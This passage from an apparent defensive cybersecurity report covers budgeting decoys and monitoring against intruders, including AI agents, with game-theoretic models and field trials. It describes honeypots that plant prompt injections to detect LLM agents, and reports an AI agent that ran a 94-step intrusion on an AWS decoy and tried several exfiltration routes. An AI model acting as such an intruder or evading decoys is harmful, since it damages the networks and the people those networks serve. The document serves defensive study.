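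2. Connect decoy alarms to an automatic but reversible response, and have a person review each case.
3. Place two or three honeytokens on the route to the most valuable system. In the questionnaire in *Hacking the Hackers*, AI models took bait in files 82 percent of the time but bait in web requests only 70 percent, so the kind of decoy matters as well as the number.
4. Choose a unit of spending and list every way of dividing the budget. Calculate the intruder's success for each type of attacker, using a low, a middle and a high value for every doubtful number.
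5. Choose a plan that does tolerably in all of these cases, even if another does slightly better in the middle one. If the best plan changes completely between the low and high values of one number, spend a little on measuring that number before buying anything else.
6. Check the plan by moving one unit at a time, and then by moving two units together into a decoy and monitoring.

### Signs of a misallocated budget

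The clearest sign that a firm has too many decoys is a decoy alarm that nobody noticed until an investigation weeks later. The firm should then stop adding decoys and spend the money on responding to alarms from the ones it has.

If a customer or the police report a break-in and no decoy raised an alarm, the cause is harder to identify. The decoys may have been off the intruder's route, too well hidden, or too easy to recognize. A tester can help tell these apart by attacking the network with and without the obfuscation. Extra monitoring would not have helped, because there was no alarm to answer.

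The signs of too much obfuscation usually appear among the firm's own staff. Administrators lose track of which machine does what, keep private lists of the real names, or set off decoys by mistake. Obfuscation then also takes up monitoring time, because someone must respond to each false alarm.

A more general warning sign is a budget with separate targets for each type of defense, such as the number of decoys planted or alerts closed. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) jointly chooses sensors and the computing power to process their data, under a single set of limits on cost, capacity and false alarms. A small firm can do something similar by asking how much less often an intruder would succeed after each proposed purchase, given the defenses it already has.

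## Planning for attackers who learn

The budget example in the last section treated the trap rate as fixed. In practice, attackers come back, share what they have found and update their tools, while the defender sees each attack and can change the plan before the next one. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Repetition lets the defender estimate numbers that were guesses in the single game, but it also gives attackers a reason to mislead the defender and time to work out which systems are fake.

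### Learning payoffs from attackers' replies

A monitoring plan depends mostly on the attacker's payoffs, which the defender usually knows poorly. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) shows that a defender can learn what it needs by trying different plans and observing where the attacks go.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a firm has a design archive, a payroll server, and one analyst who can watch only one of them at a time. The firm loses 1 if either is breached. The attacker gains 3 from breaching the archive, 1 from breaching the payroll server, and 0 if caught. The firm doesn't know how much the attacker gains from each system.

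If the analyst watches the archive half the time, the attacker expects 1.5 from the archive and 0.5 from the payroll server, and attacks the archive. If the analyst watches the archive 90 percent of the time, the attacker expects 0.3 and 0.9, and switches to the payroll server. The switching point lies between 50 and 90 percent. The firm can locate it to within a twentieth of a percentage point in ten more trials by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. The switching point is 75 percent, where the attacker expects 0.75 from either system. Since 75 is three times 25, the firm also learns that the attacker values the archive three times as much as the payroll server. The firm doesn't learn the actual amounts, but it can find its best plan without them. That plan is to watch the archive just under 75 percent of the time and the payroll server for the rest, which limits the firm's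 expected loss to about 0.25 per attack.

With more systems, the possible plans divide into regions, one for each system the attacker might choose. Letchford and colleagues find a plan in each region by trying plans at random, then search along lines between the regions to locate the boundaries. The number of trials grows with the number of ways to assign the guards, which is very large in a security game. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) avoids this by searching over coverages instead, so the number of trials grows roughly as *n*^6.5 for *n* systems. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) cuts this to *n*³. For ten systems, this reduces the count from about 3 million to 1,000, before multiplying by factors that depend on the precision required.

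A firm that changed its plan every week would need 19 years to run 1,000 trials, and each trial counts only if the attacker sees the new plan before responding. The method is more practical on an isolated copy of the network, where the firm can tell a publicly available model the coverages and run it as often as it likes. Because AI agents vary from run to run, the firm should repeat each trial and look for the coverage at which the model's most common choice changes.

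These methods can fail when the attacker chooses a particular system only under a very narrow range of defense plans, because the search may never find that range. Blum and colleagues therefore assume that every such range has a minimum size. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes further cases in which the methods of Letchford and Peng fail. Blum and colleagues consider experimenting on live attackers reasonable against smugglers but questionable against terrorists. By the same reasoning, a firm can experiment with how it monitors failed sign-ins, but not with how it protects the only copy of its customer records.

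### Attackers who change from round to round

These methods assume that the same kind of attacker keeps coming. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) drops that assumption. In each round, the defender picks a plan and then faces one attacker from a known list of types. The defender doesn't know in advance which type is coming, and the order may be the worst possible for the defender.

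Balcan and colleagues judge the defender by regret, the difference between what the defender lost and what the best single plan, chosen in hindsight, would have lost to the same attackers. If ℓₜ(*c*) is the expected loss when the attacker in round *t* meets plan *c*, and *c*ₜ is the plan the defender used in that round, the regret after *T* rounds is

Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(cₜ) − min over c of Σₜ ℓₜ(c)

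In the earlier example with two model families, the plan built for family A lost 3.78 on average against an even mixture, while the best plan for the mixture lost 3.50. A firm that used the first plan for 100 attacks would have a regret of 28. If it switched after 20 attacks, its regret would stop growing at 5.6, an average of 0.056 per attack after 100 attacks and 0.0056 after 1,000. A no-regret method is one whose average regret shrinks toward zero in this way.

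When comparing defense plans, a firm has to consider how the same attackers would have responded to each one. If every recorded attack hit the test machine, a firm that looked only at the targets would conclude that it should have watched that machine all the time, but the attackers would then have gone for the database.

A standard way to keep regret low is to give each plan a weight, choose plans at random in proportion to their weights, and after every attack reduce each plan's weight according to the loss the firm would have suffered under it. Suppose the weights start equal and the firm multiplies each one by 1 minus a twentieth of the loss. An attack from family A multiplies the weight of the plan for A by 0.822 and that of the mixture plan by 0.80. An attack from family B multiplies the weight of the plan for A by 0.80 and that of the mixture plan by 0.85. After 200 attacks, half from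 each family, the firm is about 28 times as likely to use the mixture plan as the plan for A.

To update the weights, the firm must know which family attacked. A firm that sees only the target has to use some rounds to test plans and estimate what other plans would have lost. In Balcan and colleagues' guarantees, average regret falls in proportion to 1/√*T* when the defender sees the attacker's type and to 1/*T*^(1/3) when it sees only the target. Cutting average regret to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many attacks in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second, so a honeypot that identifies the attacking model also helps the defender learn faster.

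Balcan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee low regret if the attacker can be of any type. New AI models arrive every few weeks, so a firm should add each popular one to its list of attacker types and expect to do badly against it at first. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) extends this approach to defenders who see extra information before each round, such as how congested the network is.

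### Attackers who mislead the defender

Low regret doesn't protect a defender from an attacker who pretends to be a different type. The defender learns the best plan against the behavior it saw, which may be poor against the attacker's real interests. Letchford and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a new attacker arrives in every round or that the attacker doesn't think ahead.

In the two-system example, suppose the attacker acts as though the archive were worth only 1, the same as the payroll server. When the firm tries watching the archive 60 percent of the time, an honest attacker would attack the archive, for an expected payoff of 1.2. The pretender attacks the payroll server, for an expected payoff of 0.6. The firm concludes that the attacker values the two systems equally and splits its monitoring evenly. The attacker then attacks the archive every time, which is consistent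 with the pretense because both systems now offer the same payoff under the pretended values.

| | Coverage of archive | Coverage of payroll server | Attacker expects | Firm expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Misleading attacker | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Gan and colleagues leave out what the attacker loses by pretending while the firm is learning. In the search described above, the attacker gives up about 8.4 in total over the last ten trials. It then gains an extra 0.75 on every attack, so it recovers this loss after 12 attacks.

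Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker's best lie leads the defender to the plan that minimizes the defender's worst possible loss. Nguyen and Xu proved the same result independently in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019). For the firm with the database, mail server and test machine, this is the equal-loss plan from earlier. The lie raises that firm's expected loss from 3.56 to 3.87 and the attacker's payoff from 3.33 to 3.81. Since the firm can calculate the equal-loss plan without information about the attacker, an attacker who lies well makes the learning worthless. But the lie can't raise the firm's expected loss above 3.87, so a firm that is doing much better than its equal-loss plan has more to lose from being misled.

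In one of Nguyen and Xu's examples, there are three targets, and the defender watches each a third of the time if the attacker is honest. The attacker's best lie leads the defender to stop watching the third target altogether, which the attacker then takes. An attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's has no reason to lie, because the defender's best plan against it is already the equal-loss plan. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) found in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that learning methods can be manipulated in Stackelberg games generally, although the equal-loss result depends on the structure of security games.

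The defender can respond by committing to a policy, a rule for which plan to adopt after each possible lesson. Suppose the firm knows that attackers either value the archive three times as much as the payroll server or value the two equally. If the attacker seems to value them equally, the firm watches the archive 50 percent of the time and the payroll server 49 percent. An attacker who really valued them equally would now go for the payroll server. An attacker who prefers the archive must do the same to keep up the pretense of valuing them equally, for an expected payoff of 0.51. It would expect 0.75 if it revealed its preference, so it has no reason to pretend. When the attacker truly values the two systems equally, the firm loses only 0.01 by following this policy. The firm must reduce coverage of the right system, however. If it watched the payroll server less when the attacker seems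 to prefer the archive, the attacker would go for the payroll server, which the firm would be watching only 24 percent of the time.

Gan and colleagues give a fast method for finding the defender's best policy when the list of attacker types is finite. In their simulations, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little when the types were random, but lost a lot when the list included a type exactly opposed to the defender, because every other type then had an incentive to imitate it. The best policy recovered most of that loss.

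The policy works only on an attacker who cares about later rounds. An attacker who is about to leave can stop pretending and take the archive. Most users of a shared tool such as ARTEX probably have little reason to lie, since each would bear the whole burden of laying a false trail but share the benefit with the rest. A single group running thousands of attempts is more worrying, because it can easily fill a firm's records with misleading activity. Scanning a server the attacker doesn't want takes almost no effort, whereas ignoring a valuable server after gaining access gives up an opportunity. The firm should therefore learn mainly from what intruders do once inside, and count each campaign once however many attempts it makes.

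### How quickly decoys wear out

Attackers also learn about decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which AI agents told how to recognize decoys identified 97 percent of them, compared with 19 percent without that help. The test used open-source honeypots, which anyone can study, so custom decoys may stay effective longer. General suspicion seems to help attackers much less than specific knowledge. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to be skeptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, yet in five reports ARTEX labeled one item a decoy and presented another planted secret as genuine.

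If an agent avoids every decoy it identifies, a decoy works 81 percent of the time before attackers learn its giveaways and 3 percent afterwards. That assumption is pessimistic, because the AI models in the questionnaire often attacked traps they had recognized. Suppose also that attackers have a 10 percent chance of learning the giveaways at the end of each month, and that they all learn them at once, as they would through an update to a shared tool.

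Let *a* be the decoy's effect before attackers learn, *b* its effect afterwards, and *p* the monthly chance of learning. The decoy is still unknown in month *m* if attackers have failed to learn *m* − 1 times, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1). Its expected effect in that month is

b + (a − b)(1 − p)^(m − 1)

If the firm replaces the decoy every *N* months, its average effect is the mean of this expression over months 1 to *N*. The powers of (1 − *p*) form a geometric series that adds up to [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]/*p*, so

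average effect = b + (a − b) × [1 − (1 − p)^N] / (pN)

Replacement every four months gives an average of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for yearly replacement. The four-month average is 0.03 + 0.78 × (1 − 0.9⁴)/0.4, and the yearly average is 0.03 + 0.78 × (1 − 0.9¹²)/1.2.

The gain of 20 percentage points has to cover the cost of two extra replacements a year. Suppose a decoy that always worked would be worth $2,000 a month to the firm. The table shows the decoy's monthly value minus the monthly cost of replacement, at three prices for a new set of decoys.

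| Replaced every | Average effect | Net monthly value if a new set costs $100 | If it costs $600 | If it costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 81% | **$1,520** | $1,020 | −$1,380 |
| 2 months | 77% | $1,492 | $1,242 | $42 |
| 3 months | 73% | $1,436 | **$1,269** | $469 |
| 4 months | 70% | $1,376 | $1,251 | $651 |
| 8 months | 59% | $1,158 | $1,096 | **$796** |
| 12 months | 50% | $985 | $943 | $743 |

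Planning decoys with Roh and colleagues' system costs about $2 per application in model fees, which is close to zero on this scale. The main cost of replacing decoys is therefore the staff time spent checking the new ones and making sure they don't disturb real users. A firm that can cut this to an hour should replace its decoys monthly, while one that needs several days should wait longer.

The 10 percent monthly chance that attackers learn the decoys' giveaways is a guess, and the right replacement interval depends on it. At 30 percent a month, the average effect falls to 24 percent with yearly replacement and 52 percent with replacement every four months, and the best interval at $600 shortens from three months to two. In the six-unit budget, decoys were worth buying only if at least 79 percent of intruders were the type that usually takes bait, with the rest recognizing nearly every decoy.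 Here all intruders usually take bait until attackers learn the giveaways, and afterwards all of them recognize nearly every decoy, so the giveaways must stay unknown for at least 79 percent of the time on average. At a 10 percent monthly chance of learning, they stay unknown for 82 percent of the time with replacement every five months and 78 percent with replacement every six, so five months is the longest interval that justifies buying decoys.

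A new decoy helps only if it lacks the old one's giveaways. If attackers recognize a honeypot by its software, changing its fake password leaves its effect at 3 percent. The firm can also test its decoys with an AI agent each month and replace them only when the agent starts to recognize them. If the test always detected this immediately, the firm would buy a new set every ten months on average and keep the decoys' effect at the full 81 percent. At $600 a set, the net value would be $1,560 a month, up to about $290 more than with replacement on a fixed schedule. But the agent has only the information the firm has given it, so the firm still needs a fixed schedule in case attackers have learned something the firm doesn't know.

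### Publishing a countermeasure or holding it back

Publishing a countermeasure helps other defenders, but it also helps attackers learn to counter it sooner. Suppose publishing a decoy raises the monthly chance that attackers learn to counter it from 10 to 30 percent. For the firm that invented the decoy and replaces it every four months, the average effect drops from 70 to 52 percent. If 99 other firms that had no decoys copy it, each gets an average effect of 52 percent. Publication then benefits defenders as a group but hurts the inventor, so inventors left to themselves will tend to publish too little.

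Defenders can reduce this conflict by publishing the method and keeping the details private. A firm loses little if attackers know that it uses honeytokens, but a lot if they know which file holds one. *Say Shibboleth* publishes both its traps and the process its AI agents use to build and test new ones. If each firm ran the process, attackers would have to learn many different traps. But attackers could also run it and look for what the resulting traps have in common, so firms should add their own variations. When defenders discover giveaways in each other's decoys, it is better to share them privately until the owners have fixed them.

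If attackers can learn a countermeasure only through its use, with a 10 percent chance each month, it will work for an average of ten months whenever a firm starts using it. Saving an unusually good countermeasure for later therefore helps only if later attacks will do more damage than current ones. Waiting is also risky, because other defenders may reveal the same idea or a new model may be immune to it. If an unused countermeasure has a 5 percent chance of becoming useless each month, it has only a 54 percent chance of still working after a year, so attacks a year from now would have to be about 1.85 times as damaging to justify the wait.

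Using the countermeasure selectively is usually better than saving it. In the six-unit example, the plan with two decoys and four units of monitoring let through 10.6 percent of intruders. If the firm showed its best lure only to those intruders, and the chance of attackers learning to recognize it were proportional to the number who saw it, the lure would last about nine times as long as if every intruder saw it, and would still protect the systems that matter most. The main exception is a flaw in a popular attack tool that its makers could fix as soon as they noticed it. A defender who finds such a flaw should probably coordinate with others before using it.

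### FlipIt and the timing of hidden moves

Defenses other than decoys also wear out. An attacker may steal a password or take over a server without the owner noticing, and the owner may unknowingly take it back by changing the password or reinstalling the server. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game with a single resource, which belongs to whoever moved last. Either player can move at any time, at a cost, and finds out who held the resource only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it holds the resource minus the cost of its moves per unit of time.

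In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The attacker then moves at most once between two defender moves, at a random moment, and holds the resource for half of that interval on average. If the defender moves at rate *r*_D and the attacker at rate *r*_A, the attacker holds the resource for a share *r*_A/(2*r*_D) of the time. By weighing this share against the cost of moving, van Dijk and colleagues found the stable rates. If a move costs the defender *k*_D and the attacker *k*_A, and the defender's moves are cheaper, the rates are

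r_D = 1/(2k_A) and r_A = k_D/(2k_A²)

If the attacker's moves cost less than the defender's, the two players swap roles. The table gives the cost of a move as the number of days of control a player would give up to avoid making it.

| Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Defender in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days | 87.5% |
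| 1 day | 0.25 days | 8 days | 2 days | 12.5% |
| 0.05 days | 0.25 days | 0.5 days | 2.5 days | 90% |

Between the first and second rows, the cost of an attack falls by a factor of 16, as it might when an AI agent takes over the work. The defender still changes the password every eight days but now controls it only an eighth of the time, and that control is worth no more than the changes cost. In the third row, the defender automates the change and regains the advantage. The player whose moves cost more always scores zero.

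A defender who moves often enough can make attacking unprofitable. If the defender moves more often than once every 2*k*_A, each attack gains the attacker less time in control, on average, than its cost, *k*_A. With an attack cost of 0.25 days, the defender has to move more than twice a day. That rate is unrealistic for passwords that people must remember, but practical for credentials that only software uses and for virtual machines, which a firm can rebuild from a clean copy.

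Changing a password at regular intervals is the best choice against an attacker who gets no information during the game. But an attacker can find out whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, and an AI agent can do this all day. If the attacker knows that the defender changes the password every Monday morning, it can steal the new one on Monday afternoon and keep it for nearly a week. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can remove this advantage by making a change equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one happened. The attacker then does best by moving at regular intervals, as if it had learned nothing. In their experiments, the defender scored even higher by waiting a fixed time after each change before starting the random wait.

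Random timing makes a defense less effective when attackers aren't tracking its schedule. If the firm replaced its decoys with a one-in-four chance each month, instead of exactly every four months, their average effect would fall from 70 to 63 percent. A firm should therefore randomize the timing of password changes, which attackers can easily detect, but can replace its decoys on a fairly regular schedule.

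The original game has one resource and instant takeovers. *FlipThem* (2014) extends it to several resources, and Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* makes the attacker spend a random time searching after each of the defender's moves. These versions still measure the share of time that each side is in control, which suits an attacker who wants lasting access, such as a spy reading mail, but fits data theft poorly. An intruder who holds a database password only 10 percent of the time can still copy every record, so frequent password changes don't replace a limit on how much data can leave the network.

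## Testing a plan in the field

Many of the numbers in the plans described so far are guesses, including how reliably attackers choose, how often they take bait and how much obfuscation slows them. A defender can replace these guesses with measurements by trying a plan on a real or realistic network. The longest record of such trials comes from physical security, where agencies have used security games since 2007.

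### Security games in use

| System | User and first year of use | What it allocates | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, 2007 | Road checkpoints and dog teams | Several types, each replying perfectly |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, 2009 | Armed marshals on flights | Perfect reply |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard, Boston, 2011 | Boat patrols in ports | Quantal response |
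| TRUSTS | Los Angeles County sheriff, trials from 2012 | Ticket inspections on trains | Many riders, each weighing the fare against the fine |
| PAWS | Wildlife rangers, trials from 2014 | Foot patrols against poachers | A form of quantal response, later machine learning |

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) evaluated ARMOR mainly by calculation in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. Using the game's payoffs, they found that three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored better than six placed at random. The result holds only if the payoffs and the attacker model are right, so it is the same kind of evidence as the worked examples in earlier sections. The police also found guns at the randomized checkpoints, but nobody knows how many a different schedule would have found.

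The public evidence on IRIS is thinner because the air marshals keep their schedules secret. The service extended IRIS to more flights after the first trials, which suggests that its managers were satisfied but does not measure security. Because a marshal who flies out must also fly back, the solver has to assign each unit a compatible set of flights.

*PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) compares Coast Guard patrols in Boston before and after the switch to game-theoretic schedules. The earlier patrols followed a cycle with regular dips in activity that an observer could have learned, and the new ones did not. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers also judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent. People who worked in the harbor reported seeing more patrols, although the number of boats had not changed. A network defender can also check for predictability by logging when analysts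 look at each system and testing whether a simple program can predict the next look.

TRUSTS dealt with a much more common offense, fare evasion. The Los Angeles trains had no ticket barriers, a ticket cost $1.50 and the fine was about $100, so a rider who cared only about money would pay whenever the chance of inspection was above 1.5 percent. In early trials, arrests, citations and emergencies kept pulling officers off their schedules, and the rest of the day's plan no longer made sense. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote plans that specify what an officer should do after any interruption, and delivered them through a phone app (*Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, 2014). Over 21 days of patrols, officers who followed these plans caught more evaders per half hour than officers who followed random schedules. Security analysts get interrupted just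 as often, so a monitoring plan should also specify where an analyst goes after dealing with an incident.

PAWS, which predicts where poachers will set wire snares, has had the best-controlled tests. Its first route planner produced routes over ground that rangers could not walk, and its developers rebuilt the planner after early trials in Uganda and Malaysia. They also came to rely on machine learning from past patrol records to predict poachers' choices.

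*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-month test of the predictions in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. Rangers patrolled 5 areas that the model rated high-risk and 22 that it rated low-risk. They found 15 signs of snaring along 130 kilometers in the high-risk areas and 4 along 322 kilometers in the low-risk areas. The high-risk areas had about nine times as many signs per kilometer.

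Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2020), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, ran similar tests at Murchison Falls in Uganda and the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They rated areas as high, medium or low risk but did not tell the rangers the ratings, so the ratings could not affect how hard the rangers searched. In Cambodia, too, rangers found most of the snaring in the areas rated high and little or none in those rated low.

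These tests show that the model can rank areas by risk, but not that it does so better than an experienced ranger, because no group of rangers chose areas for comparison. They tested the prediction rather than the patrol plan built on it, and did not measure how many animals the patrols saved.

### Why prevention is hard to count

An airport will usually go a year without an attack whether its security plan is good or useless. Suppose researchers assigned a new plan to one group of sites, left an equal group unchanged, and the plan halved the number of attacks. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, they would need about 46 attacks in the unchanged group and 23 in the other. If the unchanged sites averaged one attack every 20 years, each group would need about 920 sites for a year. There is only one Los Angeles airport, and no police chief would leave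 half of the country's airports on a plan believed to be worse.

Counting catches instead of attacks can mislead, because catches depend on both the number of attacks and how well defenders detect them. Inspectors may catch more fare evaders because they are in the right places or because more people have stopped paying. Rangers find snares only where they look. Similarly, a rise in decoy alarms can mean that a firm's decoys have improved or that it has more intruders. Attackers may also respond to a good plan by moving to a less protected site, which looks like success to one defender but does not reduce attacks overall.

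Network defenders can test a plan by attacking an isolated copy of their own network hundreds of times, which nobody can do with an airport. Serious break-ins at any one firm are still rare, however, so it is hard to measure whether a plan prevents them. Failed sign-ins are common, but a plan that reduces them does not necessarily reduce break-ins.

### The British decoy trials

The largest organized effort to try decoys in working networks is British. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the early lessons in *Cyber deception trials*, published on December 15, 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 121 organizations and 14 suppliers took part. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* adds that the work included ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment.

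The agency had five findings:

1. Measures of outcome are hard to produce, and decoys without the right data and context generate noise.
2. Suppliers use inconsistent terms, so buyers struggle to tell what a product does.
3. Organizations lack impartial advice, real case studies and reassurance that the tools are safe and effective.
4. A badly configured decoy can miss intruders, give false confidence or even let attackers in, and decoys need regular updates as the network changes.
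5. Ninety percent of the organizations prefer not to advertise that they use decoys, although some research suggests that attackers who know about decoys become less confident.

Most participants believed that decoys were valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of threat. But neither account of the trials describes a comparison group or gives the number of intrusions caught. The trials are good evidence about how organizations work with decoys, including how often confusion and neglect interfere, but weak evidence about how many intruders decoys stop.

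The finding on secrecy is worth testing properly because announcing the use of decoys costs almost nothing. The Tularosa study of penetration testers left open whether such an announcement works when no decoys are present.

The NCSC plans to deploy at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud systems and two million honeytokens. This would be a rare chance to measure how well decoys prevent intrusions. If the agency chose at random which organizations received decoys first, those still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and none would wait long.

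The trial would have to be much larger than the present one. If 5 percent of organizations suffer a serious break-in each year, half of the current 121 organizations would have about three break-ins in a year, far short of the 46 needed to detect a halving. Decoys may not reduce the number of break-ins, since most decoys act after the intruder is inside. Time to detection and the amount of data lost would be more sensitive measures.

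### Counting AI agents in the wild

A defender also needs to know what share of real intruders are AI agents, because AI agents take bait more often than people do. With the six-unit budget, decoys were worth buying only if most intruders were the type that takes bait.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), from the research group Palisade Research, was the first systematic attempt to count AI agents among intruders. Reworr and Volkov put an apparently vulnerable remote-login server at ten internet addresses in several countries, listed it on search engines that hackers use, and gave some copies sensitive-sounding names. To tell agents from ordinary scripts, they planted prompt injections in the server's greeting, replies and files that asked the visitor to do something extra, a request a script could not understand.

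A person could also follow the planted text, so the researchers measured response times. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. The planted text was still needed because scripts also respond quickly, in 0.67 seconds on average. A visitor therefore had to pass both tests to count as a confirmed agent.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or about one in a million, came from potential agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since the delays between commands often exceeded ten seconds. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 3 confirmed agents and 14 potential ones, which came from seven addresses. The next 8.5 million interactions had added only six potential agents, so the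 rate had not risen.

These counts are minimums, because the method misses every agent that ignores the planted text. If the servers caught one agent in 100, the 14 would imply 1,400, still only about one in 12,000 interactions. The larger bias may come from which attackers visit such a server. Most of its traffic comes from scripts that guess passwords at random addresses, and an agent sent to break into a particular company has no reason to go there. Reworr and Volkov note that they could have missed attackers who concentrate on better-protected targets.

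No count from 2026 uses the same method, and the closest figures measure other things. In December, Amazon Web Services (AWS) described a single suspected agent on MadPot, its network of decoys. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that the intruder worked almost without human help. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) gives the sequence of events. The decoy posed as a server that offers tools to AI models, including one that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. The intruder picked out that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, tried the fake credentials within ten seconds, and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of copying out the data, moving to another when one failed.

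AWS had only "moderate confidence" that this was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and an ordinary script would not have been able to use them. But a carefully written script could have been as fast.

MadPot also recorded 6.2 million attempts to exploit flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first. Any kind of attacker could have made these attempts, so the count does not show how many attackers were AI agents. *OllamaDrama* (2026) has the same limitation. Its decoy AI servers logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days that summer.

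Attacks can also be counted without decoys. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks with stated or suspected use of AI from January 2023 to November 17, 2026, of which 177 date from 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of the 289, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The list grows with the number of attacks, but also with the attention journalists and security firms give the subject. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the logs of a web-scanning service and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents, along with three attempts to hack public data providers. They link at least some of that activity to agents previously attributed to OpenAI, so an agent that trips a decoy is not always run by a criminal.

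Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded in May that policymakers had no empirical basis for assessing the threat. They urged people who already run honeypots to record agent activity. The share of agents among all internet traffic matters less to a single firm than their share among intruders who get inside. Decoys on the internal network are the best place to measure the share among intruders, because few of the scripts that flood internet-facing servers reach them.

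### A comparison with plain blocking

A useful trial compares at least three versions of the same network. One keeps the existing defenses. Another adds plain blocking, in which an alarm shuts the visitor out. The last adds the plan under test, such as a set of lures or a shadow copy. All versions should face the same attackers, and the firm should spend whatever the cheaper versions save on ordinary measures such as patching, so that a plan does not win only because it costs more.

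Without a version that only blocks detected intruders, a trial cannot separate the value of detection from the value of the response that follows. The tests of the shadow copy did not separate the two. A firm that could get the same protection from plain blocking would not have to run a second copy of every application.

The experimenters must also decide whether to replace real machines with decoys or add decoys alongside them. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, explains that the Tularosa team considered a 50-machine network with 25 real machines and 25 decoys. They instead added 50 decoys to 50 real machines, because firms use decoys this way and because it let them compare attacks on the same real machines in every group. However, participants with decoys also had a larger network to search, which accounts for some of the delay.

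The attacker's task should have a defined goal. The Tularosa participants could report whatever they thought important, and scoring their reports took so much work that it delayed the results. A test on a copied network can set a clear goal, such as reading one marked customer record, and still let the attacker report anything else of value.

### How many runs

Because an AI agent's results vary so much from one run to the next, a single run per defense says little.

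| Success without the plan | Success with the plan | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | About 40 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |

These figures give an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the runs are independent. Running one model 200 times measures that model well but gives the firm little information about others, so it is better to spread the runs over several model families and report the results for each family separately. If a run costs $5 in model fees, 400 runs cost $2,000, which a medium-sized firm can afford.

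Software must reset the network to the same starting state before every run so that earlier attacks don't affect later ones. Tracebit built an automated test range that does this and scores whether each technique stops an agent or only slows it down. A delay helps only if defenders use the extra time. A firm could have the same test design run by a tester that has no product to sell.

Real staff should answer the alarms in at least some runs without knowing which alarms are tests, just as the rangers were not told the risk ratings. The Tularosa study had no live defenders, so it could not measure how defenders' responses change an attack.

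### Legitimate traffic

A trial with only attackers will favor the most aggressive defense, since blocking everybody stops every attack. The experimenters should therefore run ordinary activity through each version at the same time, including logins, searches, uploads, backups, vulnerability scans and the firm's own AI agents.

Ruling out rare errors takes a lot of traffic. If a defense makes no mistakes in *n* independent legitimate sessions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that it misdirects fewer than one customer in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 error-free sessions. Generating that many varied sessions is hard, so it is better to run the defense on the real network in a mode that only records what it would have done. A few weeks of this usually reveals the administrators' scripts and forgotten tools that set off decoys.

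### Attackers who expect decoys

Ferguson-Walter describes a small earlier experiment that shows why a trial needs informed attackers. The same three-person team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

| What the team knew | Were there decoys? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about decoys | Yes | 83 percent of exploits hit decoys, which were 19 percent of the machines |
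| That there were decoys | Yes | The team became more cautious and changed targets but could not pick out the decoys |
| That there were decoys | No | The team spent a long time looking and confidently labeled real machines as decoys |
| How the decoy product worked | Yes | The team avoided alarms, but only by working much more slowly |

Three participants are too few for firm conclusions, and they were learning throughout. The Tularosa study avoided the learning problem by giving each participant only one condition. It found that warned participants targeted twice as many decoys as unwarned ones and misidentified 45 percent more machines. But Ferguson-Walter now thinks the warning was too vague, because participants interpreted it in different ways.

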